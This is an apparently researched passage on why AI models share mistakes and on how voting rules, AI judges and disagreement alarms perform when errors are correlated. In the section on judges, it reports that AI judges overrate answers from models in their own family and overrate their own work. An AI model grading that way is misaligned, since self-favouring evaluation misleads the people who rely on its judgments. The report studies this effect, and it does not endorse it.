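Goel and colleagues found the same tendency with κp. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same band from other developers, which excluded pairs where a company had built one model from another. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. If the trend continues, replacing every source with a better one will give the principal fewer wrong answers, but a larger share of them will match.

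Part of this pattern may come from the choice of questions. A strong model gets most questions right, and the few it misses may be more likely than the rest to include a tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, although some are closer to the truth and may attract better models. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions could explain their result and doubted it, because similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. Their check is not conclusive, because a question that most models get right can still have one very tempting wrong option.

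### Judges that share the error

Shared errors also weaken the plan to use D as a judge. A judge that grades against its own answers will pass a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues simulated this by grading each model's answers against another model's. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company or family. They underrated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

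Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. Across the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it averaged 0.84.

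Some of that correlation is legitimate, since an accurate model deserves high marks and will also resemble an accurate judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar without making it less capable. Still, if D runs on a model that resembles A's, the owner should give D's support for A less weight than support from an unrelated judge.

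### Forecasts and Colombian law

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether AI models make the same errors in forecasting. Three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had since been resolved. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concluded that the three models amounted to a single oracle with some noise.

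That conclusion is too strong, because the calculation subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. Suppose half the answers are "yes", and two forecasters pick random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated to each other or to the events. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86, because both include the unpredictability of the events. Averaging forecasts cannot remove that unpredictability, but it is not a mistake the forecasters share.

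Spiro's figures for bias are better evidence. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 305 four-option questions without web access. (Companies have released stronger models since.) When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60% on Helm, which is an average over pairs. It may also be too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, because a single wrong answer would count as full agreement.

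A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, and that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models authoritative legal sources.

The comparison with the best model slightly understates the value of voting, because someone without an answer key may not know which model is best. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so voting would be a better choice than picking a model at random. But if the models had erred independently, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time, which means shared errors eliminated more than half of the potential gain from voting.

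Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. Strong models clustered together whichever company made them, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that competence matters more than shared training. But the clustering is weak evidence about shared mistakes, because strong models often agree by being right, and the clustering, unlike κp, does not correct for this.

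### Where the shared mistakes come from

Some apparent mistakes may be correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. If two models both give the true answer to such a question, the researcher records a matching error. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of the questions in a four-option test, and two models err independently and at random. If each model is truly right 60% of the time, they will give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the 33% expected by chance. If each is right 95% of the time, the figure is 90%, because the key is at fault on most of those questions. Errors in the key alone could therefore make better models look more alike in their mistakes.

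How much this matters depends on the test. Manrique and colleagues found that one of the ten hardest questions on Colombian law had a faulty option, "thirty percent (10%)". On other questions in that group, models tended to choose a specific, plausible option when the right answer was "none of the above" or "both". Several questions depended on a resolution that the prompt did not include, or on a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. Because all the models lacked this information, even very different ones had reason to fail together on those questions.

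All the models face the same questions, so faulty answer keys and tempting options can't easily explain why models from the same company match more often. Something about how developers build the models must also contribute. On HuggingFace, though, sharing a company or an architecture adds about 7 points each, while pairs that share neither already match 27 points more often than chance. Most of the overlap therefore comes from the questions or from something nearly all the models have in common.

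AI systems may make the same mistakes because developers train them on much the same public text. Another possible cause is *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some conclusions over others that fit its training data equally well. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of small image classifier on the same pictures. Two networks of similar design made strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other classifiers. Similar design therefore made shared mistakes more likely than shared data alone did.

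The same researchers gave several language models extra training on one set of financial news, and found more widespread correlations than among the image classifiers. To explain this, they point to the transformer architecture, which the language models shared. But those models had probably also been trained on much of the same web text beforehand, so the result can't distinguish the effect of the shared architecture from that of the shared data.

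### Whether variety helps

In principle, sources that find different questions difficult can do better than independence. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model of *forced diversity*, in which managers require teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method then has its own difficulty for each question, and the formula becomes

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + covariance of the two difficulties

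The covariance is positive if the methods tend to fail on the same questions, and negative if one tends to do well where the other fails. Suppose again that each source fails half the time on 20% of questions. If the two sources have the same hard questions, they fail together 5% of the time. If they share half of their hard questions, they fail together 2.5% of the time, and if they share none, they never fail together.

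In a follow-up on the 27 programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that caused correlated failures. In the HuggingFace data, choosing language models that differ in both company and architecture appears to lower how often their wrong answers match by about 14 points. On Helm, choosing a different company lowered it by only 2. Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, and thought that changing the architecture in this way might not be enough to keep models from making the same mistakes.

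Choosing models for variety can also reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who used language models to rank job applicants. Employers did best when each used one of the latest models from the five companies in the test, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models. Adding a weak model just because it is different may therefore do more harm than good.

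Giving sources different information helps only if the difference matters to the answer. Li and colleagues trained eight models to predict house prices, withholding a different fact from each, such as the age of the housing or the number of rooms. The models' errors were still moderately to strongly correlated, because the remaining facts were usually enough to produce similar predictions. Similarly, withholding a minor file from agent A would not make its answer independent of agent B's.

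## Choosing an answer by vote

A principal whose sources share some errors still has to choose an answer. The simplest method is to count votes. Other rules also use the sources' confidence or their predictions of each other's answers. None of these rules requires an answer key, but each relies on an assumption about which sources are wrong and why.

### One question under four rules

Suppose the owner of the vanished records asks a hundred agents whether change X caused the loss. The right answer is no, because change Y caused it. Every agent starts out 80% sure that X is to blame, because X involves a script that deletes entries. Each then inspects a different part of the system. Of the agents, 95% would find signs pointing to X if it had caused the loss, and 70% would find them even if it hadn't. The agents know both rates but not which one applies. The seventy who find such signs answer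 yes, and the other thirty answer no.

Before consulting the whole group, the owner might ask agent A the question 25 times. The answers can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. Researchers call taking the most common answer *self-consistency*. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) puts the usual improvement at 5–20% on tests of mathematics and reasoning.

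Repetition removes A's occasional slips, but it also entrenches A's favourite answer. If A gives the right answer on 60% of attempts, a majority of 25 attempts is right 85% of the time. But suppose A says yes on 80% of attempts. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer has probability q on each attempt and the right one a smaller probability p, the right answer wins a vote among N attempts with a probability of at most

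e^(−N(√q − √p)²)

With q at 0.8, p at 0.2 and 25 attempts, that is 0.7%, and it shrinks towards zero as the attempts increase.

A majority vote across all hundred agents also gives yes, by 70 to 30. Using different agents doesn't help here, because the same misleading signs fooled most of them.

The owner could then weight each vote by the agent's confidence. By Bayes' rule, an agent that found signs against X is 84% sure of yes, and one that found none is 60% sure of no. The weighted totals are 59 for yes and 18 for no. Choosing the answer with the highest average confidence also gives yes.

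Under the *surprisingly popular* rule, each agent also predicts what percentage of agents will say yes. An agent that found signs against X thinks there is an 84% chance that the yes rate is 95% and a 16% chance that it is 70%, so it predicts 91%. An agent that found none predicts 80%. The average prediction is 88%, but only 70% say yes. The rule selects "no" because it received more votes than the agents predicted, and is the only one of these rules to get the question right.

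### Why surprise can point to the truth

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, introduced the rule with a question about the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly think it is Philadelphia and expect others to agree. The few who know it is Harrisburg also expect most people to say Philadelphia. Almost everyone therefore predicts a large vote for Philadelphia, but the actual vote is smaller because the informed minority votes for Harrisburg.

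The rule works because an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. Agents that are unsure whether the answer is true predict a vote share between these two rates, but the actual share is the higher rate if the answer is true and the lower rate if it is false. If X had been guilty, 95% of the agents would have said yes, more than the average prediction of 91%, so the rule would have selected yes.

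Confidence ratings cannot replace predictions of how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of people say yes with a confidence of 2/3, and the rest say no with a confidence of 5/6. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must treat the two questions alike, so it gets one wrong. Predictions distinguish them, because people expect about 81% to say yes to the first question and 42% to the second.

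In tests on 490 questions, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people tended to predict that others' answers would split almost evenly. Such predictions add little information and make the rule more likely to choose the majority answer.

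The rule assumes that some sources have evidence for the right answer and realise that most others lack it. It can fail if no source has that evidence, or if a mistake is more common than the sources expect. If the hundred agents had predicted that 60% would blame X, the actual figure of 70% would have made the wrong answer surprisingly popular.

The rule also works best with many sources. If the owner asked only three agents of the kind described above, the rule would be right 82% of the time, averaged over guilty and innocent cases, while a majority vote would be right 84% of the time. With so few votes, one unlucky agent can make an answer look surprisingly popular. The sources must also report honestly, since an agent could promote its preferred answer by predicting few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring scheme that rewards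 honest answers and predictions.

Researchers have tried to apply the idea to machines. Classifiers don't normally predict one another's answers, so Luo and Liu (2019), in *Machine Truth Serum*, trained a second set of models to make those predictions. They trained these models on how often the classifiers agreed with one another, which requires no answer key. A second version, which learns directly when to choose the minority answer, does need correct answers for its training examples. Naman Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, applied a similar principle to a single model. He chose the answer whose probability rose most when the model was given the question, which raised the score on a test of popular misconceptions by up to 24 percentage points. The models he used, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, are now very old.

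Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Majority Voting* that the surprisingly popular rule is no better than a majority vote among modern models. They think strong models have weaker shared biases than human crowds, so the rule has less to correct. But their proof assumes conditional independence and compares the average lead each rule gives the right answer, not how often each rule is right. In their model, the two rules always pick the same answer if the sources are equally accurate and the question has two options.

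### Five models and no reliable gain

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested these rules on five open models, the largest being Qwen3-235B. They used 335 yes/no or true/false questions: 100 on general facts, 100 on common sense, 100 forecasts of events after the models' training, and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses words). The researchers also pooled the five models' answers, which gave 125 votes per question.

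None of the five rules tested gave a consistent gain over a single answer. The rules were majority vote, highest confidence, confidence weighting, weighting by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. Outside the common-sense questions, a majority vote over 25 answers scored within 4 percentage points of one model's average for a single answer in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was GPT-oss-20B, whose accuracy rose from 74% to 80% on general facts.

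This is largely because a model tends to repeat nearly the same answer, which leaves few errors that a vote could correct. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

Most tests had only 100 questions, so the margin of error was typically 8 to 10 points either way, and the study could have missed a small gain. On the forecasts, every voting rule scored close to 50%, which the researchers consider their clearest negative result. But single answers also scored between 49% and 53%. The result shows that voting cannot replace information that none of the sources has, but it is weak evidence of how voting performs when they have some.

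On common-sense questions, the majority answer scored about 23 points below the average single answer for three models, and GPT-oss-20B fell from 62.5% to 38.9%. For accuracy to fall that far, the right answer must have received at least 38% of the votes, on average, on the questions the majority got wrong. The winner of such close votes should often change when the model answers again, but on these questions changing the temperature altered the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases. A fault in the data processing seems at least as likely as a real effect of voting.

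### An exam chosen for its difficulty

On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that the surprisingly popular rule got two of 35 right (5.7%), far below the 50% expected from guessing. They also tried an inverted version of the rule, which picks the answer that gets fewer votes than predicted, and it scored 80%. They take this as evidence that answers with more votes than predicted tended to be wrong.

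A simpler explanation is the way the exam was made. Its creators screened questions against leading models and rejected those the models could answer. A model that fails a yes/no question has chosen the wrong option, and similar models will probably choose it too. This screening can push accuracy well below 50%, even if the models would do at least as well as chance on unscreened questions.

It also makes inversion look clever. Reversing any set of yes/no answers that is right 5.7% of the time yields one that is right 94.3% of the time. On an ordinary set of questions, the same reversal would usually do harm, and the inverted rule scored at about chance on the other three sets. The exam does show that models can agree on wrong answers, but it cannot show how often they do so on questions nobody selected for that purpose. (An appendix to the paper claims that the original rule brought large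 gains on this exam. The paper's own results for individual models show no such gains.)

### Agreement about nothing

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave the models questions with no right answer. They generated 10,000 random 32-character strings and told each model to answer each one with A, B, C or D. If the models' choices were unrelated, any two models would pick the same letter only as often as their general preferences for certain letters implied.

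Some pairs matched much more often. The researchers measured the excess with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sources match as often as their overall preferences predict and 1 when they always match. The highest value was about 0.35. If both models in a pair with that value used each of the four letters equally often, they would match on 51% of the strings, compared with 25% by chance.

Shared knowledge cannot explain this, because there was nothing to know. The researchers attribute it to shared inductive biases, though shared training text could also have given the models similar habits for making arbitrary choices. Either way, two sources that are both guessing may agree much more often than they would by chance, so a match on a very hard question may not mean that either has any evidence.

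The version of the paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. The new title reflects the researchers' view that voting helps in mathematics and programming because something outside the models can check the answers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because self-consistency improves mathematics scores just by counting answers, without checking them.

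### A jury that did better

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested voting across models without any outside check. Qwen3-235B, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had also used, produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or one another's work. This panel's most common answer determined which candidate to select. Liu compared this method with self-consistency, which selected the most common answer among the 12 candidates.

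| Test | Questions | Self-consistency | Jury | Whole panel agrees on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 1.4% |
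| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six problems. The gain on OlympiadBench is smaller but is better evidence because it was measured on many more questions. The gain on GPQA was not statistically significant.

Some of the improvement may come from adding models that are better than Qwen3-235B at these problems. To check this, Liu compared panels of distinct models with repeated answers from one model, keeping panel size and average accuracy the same. The distinct models still did better on AIME 2024, by 12.5 to 16.7 points. Their errors were also less correlated, at 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families, compared with 0.68 between repeated answers from one model.

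Liu also derives a formula for the most dangerous outcome, in which the whole panel agrees on a wrong answer. It depends on three quantities: the members' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between two members' errors, and the shared-error share s, which is the probability that a member who is wrong gives the one wrong answer that also attracts the others. As in Eckhardt and Lee's work, errors correlate because some questions are harder than others. For a panel of M members, the probability of unanimous error is

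s^M × the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j) ÷ (k + j)

where k = 1/ρ − 1. The product is the probability that all the members are wrong, and s^M is the probability that they are then all wrong in the same way.

If four members are each right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.5, all four are right on 49.5% of questions and all four are wrong on 12.3%. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on only 0.8%. When s is 0.5, they agree on a wrong answer on 0.8% of questions, so a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time. On a yes/no question, s has to be 1 because there is only one wrong answer. A unanimous answer is then right only 80% of the time, even though the members are just as accurate.

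A fuller version of the formula, which allows for several tempting wrong answers, predicted the panel's accuracy to within 3 points on average, but overestimated it by 10 points on AIME 2025. Without an answer key to measure a, ρ and s, the principal can still hold the vote but cannot calculate how much to trust the result.

The MMLU-Pro scores also call for caution. Liu's panel scored 46%, while 30 models in Donghwan Kim's *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) averaged 75% on a sample from the same test. If Liu's marking counted some right answers as wrong, the 14.3% rate of unanimous error is an overestimate.

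### Eleven judges with a reference answer

Votes can also work well when the sources grade answers instead of finding them. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked AI models questions about images and had eleven open models grade the replies. Their majority vote matched human graders on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single model.

The judges tended to overrate their own work, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. Voting corrects this sort of error best, because each judge favoured a different model and the other ten could outvote it.

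But the judges had a reference answer for every question, so they only had to decide whether a reply meant the same thing. That is much easier than finding an unknown truth. An owner who asked eleven models to judge agents A, B and C would have no reference answer to give them, so the owner should not expect 96%.

### Why the results differ

Yes/no questions make votes easy to count, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable setting for voting. But they have a disadvantage, because every source that is wrong must give the same wrong answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the votes of sources that are wrong can be split among many numbers, while those that are right all give the same one.

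In mathematics, a model's wrong answers sometimes cluster on a single answer. In further tests, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 200 answers from each model to every problem and examined the problems on which the most common answer was wrong. On those problems, a single answer accounted for 65–87% of a model's wrong responses on the MATH test and 20–63% on AIME. These percentages exaggerate how concentrated mistakes are in general, because they cover only problems where the vote failed. The contrast between the tests still fits Liu's results, where the gain was much larger on AIME 2024 than on MATH-500, although MATH-500 also left little room for improvement because self-consistency already scored 95%.

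Voting also depends on how accurate the sources are. It could not help with the forecasts, where the sources were guessing. In Liu's mathematics tests, at least one of the 12 candidate answers was often right even when the most common one was wrong, so a better selection method could find a correct answer.

The type of task affects both conditions. A calculation can go wrong in many unrelated ways, while a question of fact often has one popular misconception. Liu examined the science questions that the whole panel got wrong and found that the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit. For the owner of the vanished records, "Which change caused the loss?" is therefore a better question to vote on than "Did X cause it?", as long as no single harmless change looks much more suspicious than the rest.

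### When a vote beats the best source

A vote can be more accurate than most of its members but less accurate than the best one. Suppose three conditionally independent sources answer a yes/no question, and two of them are each right 70% of the time. The vote differs from the best source's answer only when the other two both contradict it. If the best source has accuracy a, the vote corrects its error with probability (1 − a) × 0.7² and changes its correct answer to a wrong one with probability a × 0.3². The vote is therefore more accurate than the best source only if a is below 84.5%, which is also the probability that two 70% sources are right when they agree. If the two weaker sources always gave the same answer, the limit would fall to 70%, so the vote could never improve on a better source.

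Adding more voters also improves accuracy only up to a limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses sources that each have a hidden score, made up of a part common to all and a part of their own. A source errs when its score falls below a threshold. If every source is 70% accurate and the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right at most about 77% of the time, however many sources vote.

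In practice, a majority vote rarely beats the group's best member. Donghwan Kim formed all 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 models and compared them on 356 MMLU-Pro questions. The vote beat the best member in only 10% of the groups, even though in every group the other members correctly answered some questions that the best member missed.

That comparison favours the best member, because Kim identified it from its score on the same questions, whereas a principal has to choose before seeing the results. When Kim picked the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of the groups, so following the model with the best record was still usually at least as good as voting.

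A principal who knows how accurate each source is can improve the vote by giving better sources more weight. Ai and colleagues show that, for conditionally independent sources and K equally likely options, the best weight for a source with accuracy x is

ln((K − 1)x ÷ (1 − x))

On a yes/no question, a source's weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. A source with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20, and one with 70% accuracy gets 0.85. Two 70% sources cannot outvote the 90% source, but three can if they all agree. The weighted vote of those four sources is right 91% of the time, only one percentage point more often than the best source alone. That gain can disappear if the three weaker sources share errors.

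But the principal may not know which source is best. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, and a source that did well on old or public questions may not do well on the current one. Agent C might be the weakest programmer of the three and still be the only one that saw the warning about the storage move. If the principal has no relevant record, a vote is safer than picking a source at random, as the test on Colombian law showed.

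The largest gains from combining models often depend on knowledge the principal lacks. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the best group of five models scored 92.5%, compared with 90.0% for the best single model. But the researchers used the same 359 questions to find that group and to score it, and they describe the difference as an upper bound. The group included a very small model that few people would have chosen in advance.

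*From Small to Large* (2026) found much the same on medical questions. A vote among all twelve models scored 88.0%, and the best single model scored 88.3%. That difference could be due to chance, but the vote cost 10.2 times as much. The best committee of four scored 89.4% at 3.1 times the cost of the best model, but choosing that committee required an answer key.

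## Disagreement as a warning of error

A principal can treat disagreement as a warning instead of settling every question by vote. The principal then acts on the answers that match, and withholds the rest or sends them to a person. This makes sense when an independent check exists but costs too much to run on every question. For the owner of the vanished records, C's differing answer might justify paying an engineer to search for Friday's backup.

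### What disagreement proves

Suppose sources A and B answer the same 1,000 questions, each with one right answer, and differ on 200 of them. On each of those 200, at least one source is wrong. Their errors therefore total at least 200, so one of them has made at least 100, an error rate of 10% or more. In general, if two sources with error rates e₁ and e₂ disagree on a share d of the questions, then

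e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

and the worse source errs on at least half of d. Corrada-Emmanuel's logical alarms rest on the same kind of reasoning.

No upper bound follows. A and B may have made the same mistake on any number of the other 800 questions.

When more than two sources answer a question that has one right answer, at least as many are wrong as fall outside the largest group that agrees. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the fact-checking company Lenz had five leading models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5) rate 997 claims from its users on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", without an answer key. The models were unanimous on 365 claims, one dissented on 246, two dissented on 274, and no verdict had a majority on the other 112. If each claim has a single best verdict, at least 246 × 1 + 274 × 2 + 112 × 3 = 1,130 of the 4,985 verdicts (23%) were wrong.

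Many of those errors may be trivial, because "true" and "mostly true" count as different verdicts. But on 109 claims, two models were three or four steps apart, so at least one of them must have been two or more steps from the best verdict. This assumes that each claim has a best verdict, which an ambiguous claim may not. For example, verdicts on the claim that slavery is illegal in every country ranged from "true" to "false", perhaps because the models interpreted "illegal" differently.

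*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared pairs of models on tests that have an answer key. Pairs of models that scored above 60% gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on MMLU-Pro and 17–32% on GPQA. If two models differ on 38% of questions, at least one of them must be wrong on at least 19%. Yang and Wang used answers that others had already collected, so their figures don't cover the newest models. When Lenz tested models in mid-2026, pairs gave different verdicts on 24–51% of claims, though its questions were vaguer and its scale left more room for verdicts that differed only slightly.

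The spread between sources is not a margin of error. Yang and Wang had eight models score pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme, then estimated the programme's effect from each model's scores. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Scores from trained human graders had given 0.44, higher than any of the models' estimates.

### When disagreement equals error

With one extra assumption, disagreement gives an estimate of the error rate instead of only a minimum. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures, varying only random choices such as the networks' starting values. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is a standard training method.) They counted how often each pair disagreed about new pictures.

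If two networks are each wrong on a share e of the pictures, they could disagree on any share from 0 to 2e. In practice, the share was close to e. In one set of tests, networks with different starting values were wrong 33.7% of the time and disagreed 30.7% of the time. When the networks also learned from different pictures, they were wrong 33.6% of the time and disagreed 34.8% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by the *calibration* of the group, or *ensemble*, that one would get by training a great many such networks. The ensemble is calibrated if the share of networks that give an answer matches how often such answers are right. For example, of the answers given by 80% of the networks, 80% should be right.

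On yes/no questions where 80% of the networks say yes, two networks picked at random disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, the correct answer is also yes on 80% of these questions, as if it came from one more network in the ensemble. A random network errs 20% of the time on those, and 80% of the time on the other 20%, where the correct answer is no. Its overall error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The same argument works at every level of agreement, so expected disagreement equals expected error over all the questions.

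If "yes" were right on only half of those questions, the networks would still disagree 32% of the time, but their error rate would be 50%. Shared errors break calibration in this way. When every network gives the same answer, calibration requires that answer to be right every time, so assuming calibration rules out unanimous mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error can't exceed a measure of how far the ensemble is from calibration. But calculating that measure requires the correct answers, which they acknowledge defeats the purpose. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular for this reason. In their test of an ensemble of 25 networks, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and worse again on pictures from a different collection. The guarantee is therefore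 weakest on unfamiliar or disputed questions, where a principal most needs it. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the observed pattern held up better than the explanation for it.

The proof also covers repeated answers from a single calibrated model. A principal who picks three commercial models can't rely on it, because those models are not random draws from a calibrated ensemble.

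### An alarm on a thousand questions

Suppose again that A and B differ on 200 of 1,000 questions, but now all the questions are yes/no and the two sources are equally accurate. The principal acts on A's answer unless B gives a different one, which counts as an alarm. An alarm is a *hit* if A was wrong and a *false alarm* if A was right. A *silent error* is a wrong answer from A that B repeats.

When the two systems give different answers to a yes/no question, exactly one of them is wrong. They differ on 200 questions, and A is wrong on half of these. Treating disagreement as a warning that A is wrong therefore produces 100 correct warnings and 100 false alarms, however many of the other 800 questions A gets wrong.

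| How the errors are related | Hits | False alarms | Silent errors | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Conditionally independent | 100 | 100 | 13 | 1.6% |
| Error rate equals disagreement | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Often shared | 100 | 100 | 400 | 50% |

The principal sees the same 200 alarms in every row. Checking all of them would correct 100 answers but wouldn't show which row applies. The principal would also have to check some answers that raised no alarm to learn that. If 60 of these, chosen at random, were all right, the principal could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unflagged answers were wrong, which would rule out the bottom two rows.

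Adding a source can expose errors that A and B share, but it also produces more alarms. With the five models that Lenz tested, an alarm on any disagreement would have fired on 63% of claims. An alarm that required two verdicts to be at least two steps apart would have fired on 23%. The narrower alarm would require much less checking, but it would miss every dispute between "true" and "mostly true", even if the difference mattered.

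### Repeated answers from one model

A cheaper alarm compares several answers from the same model. With free text, comparing the wording doesn't work, because "the nightly script" and "change X" are the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, solves this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

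−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose agent A answers ten times and never uses the same words twice. If six answers mean X, three mean Y and one means something else, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean X, it is 0. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 in both cases. High semantic entropy is a sign that the agent may be making up its answer.

A value of 0, however, only means that A keeps giving the same answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Tan and colleagues, who found that errors a model repeats consistently do not become less frequent in larger models, and that all four families of detection methods struggled with them.

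In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how often repeated answers agree on a mistake. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course put questions from GPQA and AIME to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, collecting 50 answers each time and 265,000 in all. Ding defined agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one, and checked whether the most common answer was right.

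Higher agreement went with more right answers in all twelve comparisons, but only loosely. The rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 would mean that every right answer had higher agreement than every wrong one.

The largest model's disagreement was one of the least useful warnings of error. On GPQA, full-size GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of results. Its answer was wrong in 48% of those and in 52% of all results. Flagging every result below 80% agreement would therefore catch about 150 errors per 1,000 results, wrongly flag about 80 correct answers, and miss about 370 errors, roughly seven in ten. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions but less consistent, reaching 80% agreement in 62% of results, of which 36% were wrong. In a separate comparison, telling mini to reason step by step cut the error rate among its high-agreement answers from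 39% to 28%.

GPT-4.1 was also far from the calibration that would make its rate of disagreement equal its rate of error. On GPQA, an average of 89% of its answers to a question matched the majority answer, so two answers to the same question differed at most 21% of the time. Yet at least 41% of its answers were wrong. The majority answer was right in 48% of results, and at most another 11% of answers could have been right by differing from a wrong majority.

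Some of this agreement had little to do with the questions. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and both mini and the full-size model chose option D too rarely, whatever its content. The participants also wrote their own prompts and kept no record of the exact model versions, although a small rerun with fixed versions gave a similar result.

A further test gave newer models 48 GPQA questions and collected ten answers to each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus scored only 58% overall, which is suspiciously low for such a strong model. Ding acknowledges that some questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so the true rate of confident error may be lower.

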